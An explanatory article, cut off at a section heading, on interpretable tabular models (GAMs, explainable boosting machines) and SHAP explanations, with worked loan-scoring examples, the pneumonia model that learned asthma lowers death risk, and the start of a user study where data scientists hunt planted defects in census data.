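# User studies of glass-box tabular models and SHAP for catching model errors

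## Glass-box models, SHAP and the ways a tabular model can be wrong

Tabular data are laid out like a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a patient, a loan applicant or a card payment, and each column is a feature, such as age, income or amount. A machine-learning model for tabular data takes the features of a row and returns a prediction, such as the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. Developers fit the model to past rows whose outcome they know (the training data) and usually judge it by its accuracy on other past rows they held back.

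Accuracy on the held-back rows can stay high while the model has a serious fault, because those rows come from the same records as the training data and share their peculiarities. Two kinds of technique therefore aim to let people see how a model works. A glass-box model has a structure simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A post hoc method is separate from the model and explains its behaviour after training. The most widely used post hoc method for tabular data, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides a single prediction among the features. Supporters of both approaches recommend them for finding a model's faults before those faults do harm. Researchers test that recommendation in user studies, where they give a model or its explanations to data scientists, lay people or professional analysts and record what the participants notice and do.

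### Models that people can read directly

The simplest glass-box model for a table is the linear model, a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the feature values of one row, β₁ to βₚ are fixed coefficients and β₀ is a constant. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses this model to distinguish a global explanation of the whole model, which includes the coefficient βᵢ, from a local explanation of a single prediction, which includes the product βᵢxᵢ. A sparse linear model keeps only a few features so that a person can follow the whole sum.

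Linear models are rigid. If age raises the predicted risk, ten more years must raise it by the same amount at 20 as at 70. A generalized additive model (GAM) removes this restriction by giving each feature a curve in place of a coefficient. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, wrote the standard form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the model's expected outcome for the row. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that anyone can plot to see how each value of feature j raises or lowers the prediction. The link function g relates the sum to the expected outcome. For a price, g can leave the sum as it is. For a probability, g is usually the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not), because a sum can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises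 a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1.8% only to 4.7%. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Caruana and colleagues also centre the curves, so each averages zero over the training data. Without a rule like this, a developer could raise one curve by five and lower β₀ by five, and every prediction would stay the same.

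A GAM has no way to express a combined effect, such as a missed payment that matters more for people on low incomes. The GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A heat map can show each pair term. Training first fits the best GAM it can, then ranks all possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they account for, and adds only the top few. Cross-validation, or repeated testing on held-back parts of the training data, determines how many to add.

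The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of the GA2M in InterpretML, an open-source Python package from Microsoft. Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections, each of which reduces the error left by the earlier ones. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains how the EBM stays additive under this procedure. Each correction uses only one feature, and the algorithm cycles through the features in turn, making corrections so small that the order of the features does not matter. This produces one lookup table per feature. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number for each feature and each chosen pair, adds them and converts the sum through the link function. The package's documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, gives one command that plots the curves (the global explanation) and another that sorts the looked-up numbers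 for a chosen row (the local explanation).

A model can be this readable without losing much accuracy. Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with four other methods on five datasets, scoring each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM came first or tied for first on four datasets. On the fifth, credit-card fraud, it scored 0.975, compared with 0.981 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method whose models people can't read directly.

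### How SHAP divides a prediction

Boosted trees and neural networks have no short list of curves to plot. For such models Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that employee joins, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. In SHAP the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit:

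φᵢ = Σ [ s! (p − s − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, where s is the number of features in S and p is the total number of features. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when all p features are put in random order.

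Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies three conditions. The SHAP values and the average prediction must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must receive a value of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's value must not fall.

A SHAP value is local, since it concerns one row. Software builds global explanations by combining the values from many rows into either a ranking of the features or a dependence plot. A dependence plot, the SHAP counterpart of a shape function, shows a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values.

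The formula does not specify how to leave a feature out when computing v(S), and most models need a value in every column. SHAP therefore fills the empty columns with values from a set of reference rows, called the background data, and averages the model's predictions over many such replacements. The user has to choose the reference rows.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses a GAM with three features to score applicants in points, where more points mean more risk. Everyone starts at 10 points. An income below $30,000 adds 12 points, one between $30,000 and $60,000 adds 4, and a higher one adds nothing. A missed payment in the past year adds 8. A five-year loan adds 4, and a two-year loan adds nothing. The score is the sum of these points, so the link function is the identity. Four earlier applicants serve as background data.

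| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | none | 2 years | 22 |
| B | $45,000 | one | 5 years | 26 |
| C | $70,000 | none | 2 years | 10 |
| D | $80,000 | none | 5 years | 14 |

A new applicant earns $28,000, has missed one payment and wants a two-year loan. The score is 10 + 12 + 8 + 0 = 30, and these terms are the glass-box model's local explanation.

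To calculate the SHAP value of income, we start with no feature known, so the output is the average score of the four earlier applicants, 18. We then fix income at $28,000 and copy the other two features from A, B, C and D in turn. The scores are 22, 34, 22 and 26, which average 26, so income adds 8. If the missed payment is already fixed, adding income moves the average from 24 to 32, which is 8 again. Income adds 8 in every order, so its SHAP value is 8 and the weights in the formula make no difference.

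| Feature of the new applicant | Term in the model | Average of that term over A to D | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $28,000 | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| One missed payment | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Two-year loan | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The SHAP values sum to 12, the difference between the average score of 18 and this applicant's score of 30. The model's term for loan length is 0 for this applicant, but its SHAP value is −2 because half of the background applicants took the riskier five-year loan.

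In each row of the table, a feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average. For a linear model this is βᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its mean, as Lundberg and Lee state. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the same relationship holds for every GAM without interactions. It holds even when the features depend on one another, as long as the replacement values are drawn from the background data without conditioning on the known features. If a developer has centred the curves on the background rows, the SHAP value is the height of the feature's curve at xᵢ. All of this applies on the scale where the terms add up, such as log-odds. On the probability scale, the effect of each feature also depends on the sum of the other terms.

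Practical checks agree with the proof. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM with InterpretML and ran the standard SHAP software on it. The SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, found the same correspondence in boosted trees. When such a model treats a feature additively, the SHAP dependence plot has the same shape as the feature's partial dependence plot (the average prediction as that feature varies), shifted vertically by a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explanations with the true contributions in GAMs for housing, criminal-justice and credit data. After they allowed for the averages, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 means perfect agreement in direction. LIME, an older method that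 fits a simple linear model around one case, had errors between 0.71 and 0.95.

The match no longer holds when the model includes interactions. Suppose the bank adds a pair term that gives 8 more points to anyone who has both an income below $30,000 and a missed payment. None of the four earlier applicants has both, so their average stays at 18. The new applicant's score rises to 38, the SHAP value of income goes from 8 to 12, and that of the missed payment goes from 6 to 10. Someone with the same income and the same loan but no missed payment scores 22, and their SHAP value for income is 9. Because two people with identical incomes get different SHAP values for income, no single curve can pass through both, and the points on a dependence plot scatter vertically.

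Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule that SHAP assigns each feature its own average effect, then splits whatever remains of an interaction evenly among the features involved. A person who sees only the SHAP values for one row therefore cannot tell a feature's own effect from its share of an interaction, and a feature that takes part in several interactions of opposite sign can get a value of zero. Carmichael and Scheirer also tested 2,000 synthetic models and found that the disagreement between SHAP and the true contributions grew with the number of features and interactions.

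A GAM plot and a SHAP plot of the same purely additive model carry the same information, so any difference in what people notice must come from the display. If the SHAP plot describes a different model, one with interactions, the difference could also come from the model.

### What the background data change

In the loan model without the pair term, the SHAP values change if we compare the new applicant with applicant A alone. Both have low incomes and two-year loans, so income and loan length now receive SHAP values of 0, and the missed payment receives all 8 points of the difference between their scores. The model, the applicant and the score of 30 are the same as before, but income was the most important feature and now has no importance. Both sets of values are correct, because the first explains why the applicant scores above the average customer and the second explains why the applicant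 scores above A.

A poorly chosen reference point can make SHAP values meaningless. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a gender column and a reference row of all zeros. Being male gets a value of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions. Using average values as the reference removes the discrepancy.

Researchers also disagree about how to draw the replacements. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected prediction given the known features, which means drawing from rows that resemble the applicant. To make the calculation feasible, they then ignored the resemblance and drew from all rows alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this shortcut is the right definition. In the loan example, drawing only from people with low incomes leaves applicant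 A as the sole source, so fixing income first would move the average from 18 to 22 instead of 26. With this kind of draw, SHAP no longer matches even an additive model. Chen and colleagues add that drawing from similar rows spreads credit among correlated features, including features the model does not use. This is a drawback when looking for faults in the model itself.

Drawing from all rows can create people who could not exist. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives a loan example in which one column holds age and another holds a life stage determined by age. SHAP kept the applicant's age of 35 but copied the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old, and then ranked life stage as the main driver of the prediction. When Lee and colleagues allowed only possible combinations, life stage's contribution fell to zero and age ranked first. Impossible rows do no harm in a GAM without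 pair terms, because each term is averaged separately. They cause problems in models with interactions, where people need SHAP most. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other definitions on people.

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, which is more than a billion sets for a table with 30 columns. General-purpose SHAP software uses samples instead, and these vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same software twice on one confident refusal of credit, with 100 background rows. The top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other.

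### Three kinds of error, and what counts as catching them

A defect in the training data is an error in the records, such as wrong values, duplicate categories or badly filled gaps. Suppose the bank's software records an income of 0 whenever an applicant leaves the field blank, and many of the blanks belong to wealthy customers whom nobody pressed for an answer. The income curve will then dip at exactly 0, and the model will predict a lower risk for applicants who left the field blank. Held-back rows contain the same zeros, so an accuracy test is unlikely to expose the problem, but a person who reads the curve may notice it.

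To measure whether people notice a defect, researchers plant one in the data. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this and asked data scientists about the affected features. A defect counted as found if the answer showed any confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing. This standard is lenient, because a participant who only remarks that a plot looks odd scores the same as one who traces the oddity to its source, and both were already asked about the right column. Such counts are best read as an upper limit on how many people diagnosed the defect.

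A badly wrong prediction for one case can come from a model with clean data and good average accuracy. Say the applicant with the $28,000 income spent most of the year on unpaid leave and is now back on a salary of $75,000. A score of 30 is far too high, and the explanation, 12 points for low income, is a faithful account of a mistaken score. Catching the error means moving away from the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave lay people a linear model's help in pricing apartments and defined three measures:

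- Simulation error is |m − uₘ|, the gap between the model's prediction m and the person's guess at what the model will predict.
- Deviation is |m − uₐ|, the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own final answer.
- Weight of advice is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the person's answer before seeing the prediction and u₂ the answer afterwards.

If a loan officer expects the model to give 26 points, sees that it gives 30 and settles on 20, the simulation error is 4 (30 − 26) and the deviation is 10 (30 − 20). If the officer starts at 20, sees the model's 30 and moves to 25, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the officer moved half the way to the model's answer.

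A large deviation from the model's prediction can be good or bad, depending on the case. It makes the final answer worse when the model is better than the person, but when the researchers know that the prediction is much too high, a large downward deviation counts as catching the error. A study needs both kinds of case, because otherwise a participant who distrusts every prediction would seem good at finding errors. Simulation error measures how well a person understands the model, and an officer who can predict exactly that the model will give a score of 30 may still accept that score when it is wrong.

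A pattern can also be true of the data and unsafe for the intended use. The standard example is the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients intensively. Similarly, if a bank's staff phone every customer who misses a payment and arrange easier terms, few of those customers will default, and a model may learn that a missed payment lowers risk. If the bank then used the model to grant loans without making those calls, the pattern would no longer hold. Every entry in the table is correct and the held-back rows show the same pattern, so a reader has to know how the records came about and what the model is for to see the danger.

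The appropriate response to an unsafe pattern is to decline to deploy the model, or to change it first. Kaur and colleagues asked data scientists to rate from 1 to 7 how ready a model was for deployment. People can give a low rating for any reason, from a suspicious spike in a plot to general caution, so a low rating alone is weak evidence that someone recognised an unsafe pattern. The researchers therefore also asked participants to explain their ratings.

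## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

The pneumonia model goes back to a University of Pittsburgh project in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Many of those patients would have recovered at home on antibiotics, more cheaply and comfortably. The project's doctors and computer scientists wanted a model to identify them.

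### The project and its data

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the model the group wanted. Ideally, it would need only a few findings about the patient, and a doctor could calculate the result on paper. It also had to be very reliable when it recommended treatment at home. The doctors wanted the death rate among patients it labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%.

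The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia between July 1987 and December 1988. The team fitted its models to 9,847 of them and tested the models on the other 4,352. Ambrosino and colleagues used a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". One rule labelled patients low-risk if they were under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. To make wrong low-risk labels rarer, they penalized them up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. When the penalty was 30 times as heavy, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died.

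Both papers say that all the patients in these records had received hospital care, so the records could not show how anyone would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues say they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They considered it unethical to test this assumption by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would have ended up at home.

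### How far ahead the neural networks were

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on these records, including the rule learner, logistic regression and a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums and is hard to interpret. Among the 30% of patients each model ranked as safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that reliably ranking logistic regression against the other methods would take at least 27,000 test patients, and more than two million for some comparisons.

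In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues report a larger gap on one pneumonia dataset, where the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of deaths a model flags against the share of survivors it flags by mistake at each threshold. The area equals the score Nori and colleagues used to compare the EBM with other methods, in this case the chance that a random patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a random survivor. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survivors had 20%, 8% and 5%, the model would rank five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

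The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 match a later study on a different set of patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. Its eleven models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. The results for three of the models were as follows.

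| Model | AUC with 800 training patients | AUC with 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did worse with twice as much data, and the paper suggests that the team's method of selecting variables may be the reason. With 800 patients, it was 0.033 behind the neural network. The rule learner was 0.012 behind, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the original 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the neural networks' lead over logistic regression at about 0.02. Choosing a readable model over the neural network therefore meant losing less accuracy than the headline comparison suggests.

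### The rule and the decision

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Caruana had helped train the neural networks as a graduate student. The rule learner, running on the same data, produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The 2015 paper writes this rule as HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x).

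When the computer scientists asked the doctors about the pattern, the doctors thought it was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment had brought their death rate below the average.

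The 2015 paper gives the intensive-care explanation without the "probably". The explanation is plausible and came from people who knew the hospitals, but Caruana and colleagues do not test it, and none of the 46 features in the data records intensive care. The rule appears in neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper, so the only source for how it was discovered is Caruana's recollection. The pattern is better supported, because the 2015 model learned it again from the same records.

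The neural network had been a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team chose logistic regression instead. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, dropping the asthma column, or changing the recorded outcome of every asthmatic patient to death, but they worried that the network had learned other patterns they had not found. The 2015 paper gives a hypothetical example in which pregnant women also received aggressive care and the network learned that pregnancy was safe. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight on asthma and change it.

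The published record is less clear-cut than this story. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, recommends the neural network as the best model and estimates that using it could save $1.479 billion a year. It also calls for further validation and notes that hospitals did not yet hold the necessary data in electronic form.

### Why the records made asthma look safe

Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a disease. Suppose that 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home. Hospitals send 90% of them to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 10% to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If 11% of the other patients die, a model that fits the records well must rank asthmatic patients as safer. A hospital that used this ranking to decide whom to send home would expose asthmatic patients to the 25% risk.

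In general, for a patient with features x, the model estimates

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

where the sum runs over the treatments t that hospitals gave. The admission decision requires a different quantity, the probability that this patient would die if sent home. In a dataset of hospital patients, home treatment has a weight of zero in the sum, so the records contain no information about it. More patients of the same kind would not help. Nor would a test on held-back records, where a model earns a higher AUC by ranking asthmatic patients as safe.

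*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) presents the case as a canonical example of confounding, in which the hospitals' treatment policy distorts the relation between asthma and death. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) suggests adding a column for intensive care, so that the model could represent the chain from asthma to intensive care to lower risk. But when deciding whether to admit a patient, the hospital doesn't yet know whether the patient will later go to intensive care. It would have to get a prediction for an asthmatic patient who does not, and the records may hold very few of those. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* warns that adding a treatment column may not be enough, because treatment lies on the path between the disease and the outcome.

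The 2005 study shows that including some home patients only partly solves the problem. At the threshold the team examined, the neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and according to a footnote in the paper, nobody knows how they would have done at home. The study's broader outcome may have helped a little, because it hides less of the danger when treatment succeeds. A patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure counts as a dire outcome in the 2005 data but as a survivor in the 1997 data.

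### The 2015 model and its repair

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues used the data on the same 14,199 patients to build and test a GA2M, the additive model with a limited number of pair terms. They kept the original split between training and test patients. Of all the patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features.

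| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and LogitBoost are both hard to read. The two readable additive models had higher AUCs than either, although the best and worst models in the table differ by less than 0.02. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from its flexible curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

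The graph for asthma showed a lower risk for patients who had it. Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change their average log-odds.

Deleting the asthma term and redrawing it give a patient different predicted risks. Take someone whose other terms add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%, and suppose for illustration that the asthma term is −0.4. The model then predicts 6.9%. Deleting the term brings the prediction back to 10%, as if asthma made no difference, although the doctors considered it a serious danger. Redrawing the term at +0.4 gives 14.2%. The +0.4 comes entirely from the expert's judgement, since the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients without prompt treatment. Held-back records cannot confirm a repair for the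 same reason, and a good repair may well lower the AUC. Caruana and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a repaired model.

Repairing one term can also leave traces of the pattern in other terms. In the 1997 list of variables, the number of diseases is a count over ten conditions, including asthma, so asthma still affects that column. The separate columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease probably overlap with asthma too. This overlap is also a reason to keep the asthma column during training. Without it, the other columns would take over part of its effect, where a reader is less likely to see it. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) recommend keeping every suspect feature during training, so that the unwanted effect collects in one visible term, and editing that term afterwards. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also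 describes adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining. The new model would then probably show asthma by itself as raising the risk.

### Other suspicious terms

The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained both, as it did with asthma. They wrote that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

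How a reader interprets the chest-pain term depends on the column's label. The corresponding variable in the 1997 list is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If it is the same column, it may record a symptom of the current illness, and the explanation that these patients were already receiving medical attention would be doubtful. The blood pressure label is also uncertain. The 1997 list has systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, while the 2015 list has diastolic pressure, the lower one. The two studies used the same records, so one of the labels is probably wrong, but Caruana and colleagues found nothing odd when they compared the curve with normal diastolic values.

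Some curves had strange shapes because the hospitals' data supplier recorded a 0 when a result was normal or missing. For blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, most patients had a 0, and the model gave them a lower risk. That makes sense, because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a 0, and the curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The flat curve led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, and they found no patients in that range, which they called a surprising discovery. A footnote in the 1997 paper, which one of them had co-written, already explained that normal and missing values were both stored as zero.

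The age curve stayed at about −0.27 up to age 50, then climbed to about +0.35 by age 86, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.9, other things being equal. It also had small jumps at 67 and 86 and an apparent drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the jump at 67. They thought the drop after 100 was probably not real, because few patients were that old and the error bars were wide enough to allow a constant risk. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), a set of slides by Caruana, lists "Age 105 is safer than Age 95" as something the model learned. The later slides fix the problem by forcing the curve never to fall.

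These terms need different responses. The drop after 100 is probably noise, and constraining the curve removes it. The flat stretch in heart rate comes from how the database was coded, and editing the curve can't recover the missing measurements. The chronic lung disease term may have the same problem as the asthma term. All three look like odd lines on a graph, and a reader needs the error bars, the data's documentation or a doctor to tell them apart.

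### An error that depends on the use

In later accounts, Caruana adds that whether the unedited model is wrong depends on how it is used. An insurance company that wants to predict how many pneumonia patients will die, given the care they normally receive, should use the asthma term as it stands, because removing it would make the forecasts worse. The term becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the model to decide who gets that care, and its graph looks the same in both cases. The 2022 slides describe the original model as correct for actuarial use, and in 2024 Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that such patterns are statistically true but wrong for the purpose at hand.

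The main published criticism of the case comes from Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* They argue that the 1990s researchers trained a model to predict survival with usual hospital care but wanted to use it to predict survival at home. The original team had stated the assumption that connected the two, but it failed for asthma. Lasko and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with revealing this through a readable model. They object to then changing the weights of the asthma term and others that seemed counterintuitive, because they think the real problem was that the model predicted the wrong outcome.

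This is a little unfair about the other suspicious terms, since Caruana and colleagues made those edits conditional on further investigation. But the main objection is sound, and it applies to more than asthma. If hospital care lowers the recorded risk of asthmatic patients, it probably lowers the recorded risk of many other patients too, by varying amounts. Someone reading a model can easily spot an effect that points in the wrong direction, but is likely to miss one that is only too small. Suppose intensive treatment halves the deaths among patients with some dangerous blood result. The curve for that result will still rise, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would think to edit it, even though it rises less steeply than it should for patients at home.

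*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis, focusing on the labels. The recorded deaths reflect both how ill the patients were and how well hospitals treated them, but the admission decision requires a comparison with treatment held equal. On this view, the time to catch the problem is before training, when the team chooses what to predict. A careful team could have caught it without a model, and the papers from 1995 and 1997 came close by describing the weakness in general terms. The asthma rule showed the team a specific group of patients for whom the weakness mattered.

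In *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) replied to an article about the harms of machine-learning tools for doctors. They accepted that the concerns may be appropriate but argued that they are not specific to machine learning. The pneumonia data support this argument, since logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learned the same pattern. Caruana agrees that the fault is in the data and not in the learning algorithm. But he argues that hospitals will keep using data collected for other purposes, because collecting the right data would often be unethical, so someone has to inspect what a model has learned from them.

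*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) considers the case from the perspective of a doctor who receives the finished model and must decide whom to admit. That doctor did not choose the labels and may not know that the patients in the training data received intensive care. Better study design would have protected the doctor's patients, but where the design is flawed, a doctor who can see the model's asthma term can still question it.

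### What nobody checked

The argument against the neural network rests on an inference, because nobody reported looking for the asthma pattern in the network itself. The 2015 paper reasons that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks had "certainly" found it too; the 2017 slides say "probably". Later retellings present this inference as fact. For example, *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology* (2022) states that the network had learned to predict according to the rule.

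The neural network had very likely learned the asthma pattern, since asthma was one of its inputs and the pattern helped predict the outcome. The team could have checked by running every test patient through the network twice, with the asthma column set to "no" and then "yes", and comparing the average predictions. Doing the same for all 46 features would have given a rough equivalent of the plots that post hoc tools now draw. An average can hide a pattern that holds only for some patients, such as the young, but it would probably have revealed the asthma pattern. The case is therefore good evidence that accuracy on test data is not enough, but much weaker evidence for glass-box models over post hoc explanations, because nobody tried post hoc explanations.

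Reading a model also reveals only what that model has learned. In the 2005 study, the rule learner produced 35 rules that used 22 variables, and judging by their abbreviated names, asthma was not one of them. The neural network used all 196 variables. A doctor could have read all 35 rules without finding a problem with asthma or learning how the network treated it. Caruana makes the same point about chest pain and heart disease, which the original rule learner missed and only the 2015 model revealed.

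There is also no record of how many people looked at these models and noticed nothing. Caruana writes that one does not need a medical background to question the asthma rule. The rule does look odd when printed on its own, but each finished rule set in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules. The people who found the pattern were machine-learning researchers who had built the models and could ask the doctors about it at the next meeting. By 2015 they also knew about the asthma pattern before they opened the graph. The case shows that such readers can catch an unsafe pattern, but it provides no estimate of how often other readers would.

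Larger models make the task harder. The second half of the 2015 paper covers a GA2M that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and its AUC of 0.7833 was almost the same as the 0.7835 for boosted trees. Caruana and colleagues discussed three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, instead of trying to go through the whole model. Such a list would leave out any term that lowers the risk, as the asthma term did in the pneumonia model.

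The case remains a standard argument for readable models, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) uses it to introduce the subject to economists. Caruana said in the 2024 interview that many people who use a finished medical model never want to look inside it and would rather have a red, yellow or green light. That leaves a small group, the data scientists who build the model and the clinicians who vet it with them, to catch any dangerous term before the model is used.

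## Eleven data scientists search for defects planted in census data

In 2020 Kaur and colleagues watched eleven data scientists use a glass-box model or SHAP on census data with planted defects. Unlike the pneumonia team, who found the asthma rule by chance, these researchers knew the defects in advance and could count how often participants found them. Three of the six authors (Nori, Jenkins and Caruana) had also developed InterpretML, one of the two tools in the study.

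### From interviews to a notebook

To choose realistic defects, the researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each. They asked what goes wrong when people build and evaluate models, and sorted the answers into six themes. Five concerned the data: missing values, changes over time, duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary bins. The sixth was that it is hard to improve a model by looking at only a few of its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that six interviews can't produce a complete list, but the themes agreed with earlier research on machine-learning pitfalls.

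The main study was a contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people do a task in a realistic setting and ask them about it. Twenty-four people with machine-learning experience volunteered through a company mailing list, and eleven of them took part in person. They had been in their current jobs for an average of two years, ranging from two months to six years. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their familiarity with GAMs or SHAP at 4 on average and their familiarity with the dataset at 2.

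The data came from *Adult* (1996), a UCI Machine Learning Repository dataset that researchers have used for decades. It has 48,842 rows from the 1994 US census, one per person, and 14 features such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Kaur and colleagues altered several columns and trained two models on the altered data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

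Each participant received a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code. It contained the altered data, a trained model and a tool for explaining the model. Six participants were randomly assigned a GAM from InterpretML, and the other five got the SHAP package applied to LightGBM, a fast program for boosted trees. The two models had almost the same accuracy on test data, .907 for the GAM and .904 for LightGBM.

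Both tools offered a ranking of the features, a plot for each feature and a breakdown of single predictions. A printed tutorial explained the displays and outlined the mathematics. Participants explored the notebook freely, then answered ten questions. Four were general, such as which features mattered most, and the other six each dealt with one of the themes from the interviews. With every answer, they also rated how well they understood the plots and how reasonable they found the explanations.

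### How the filled-in ages produce a spike

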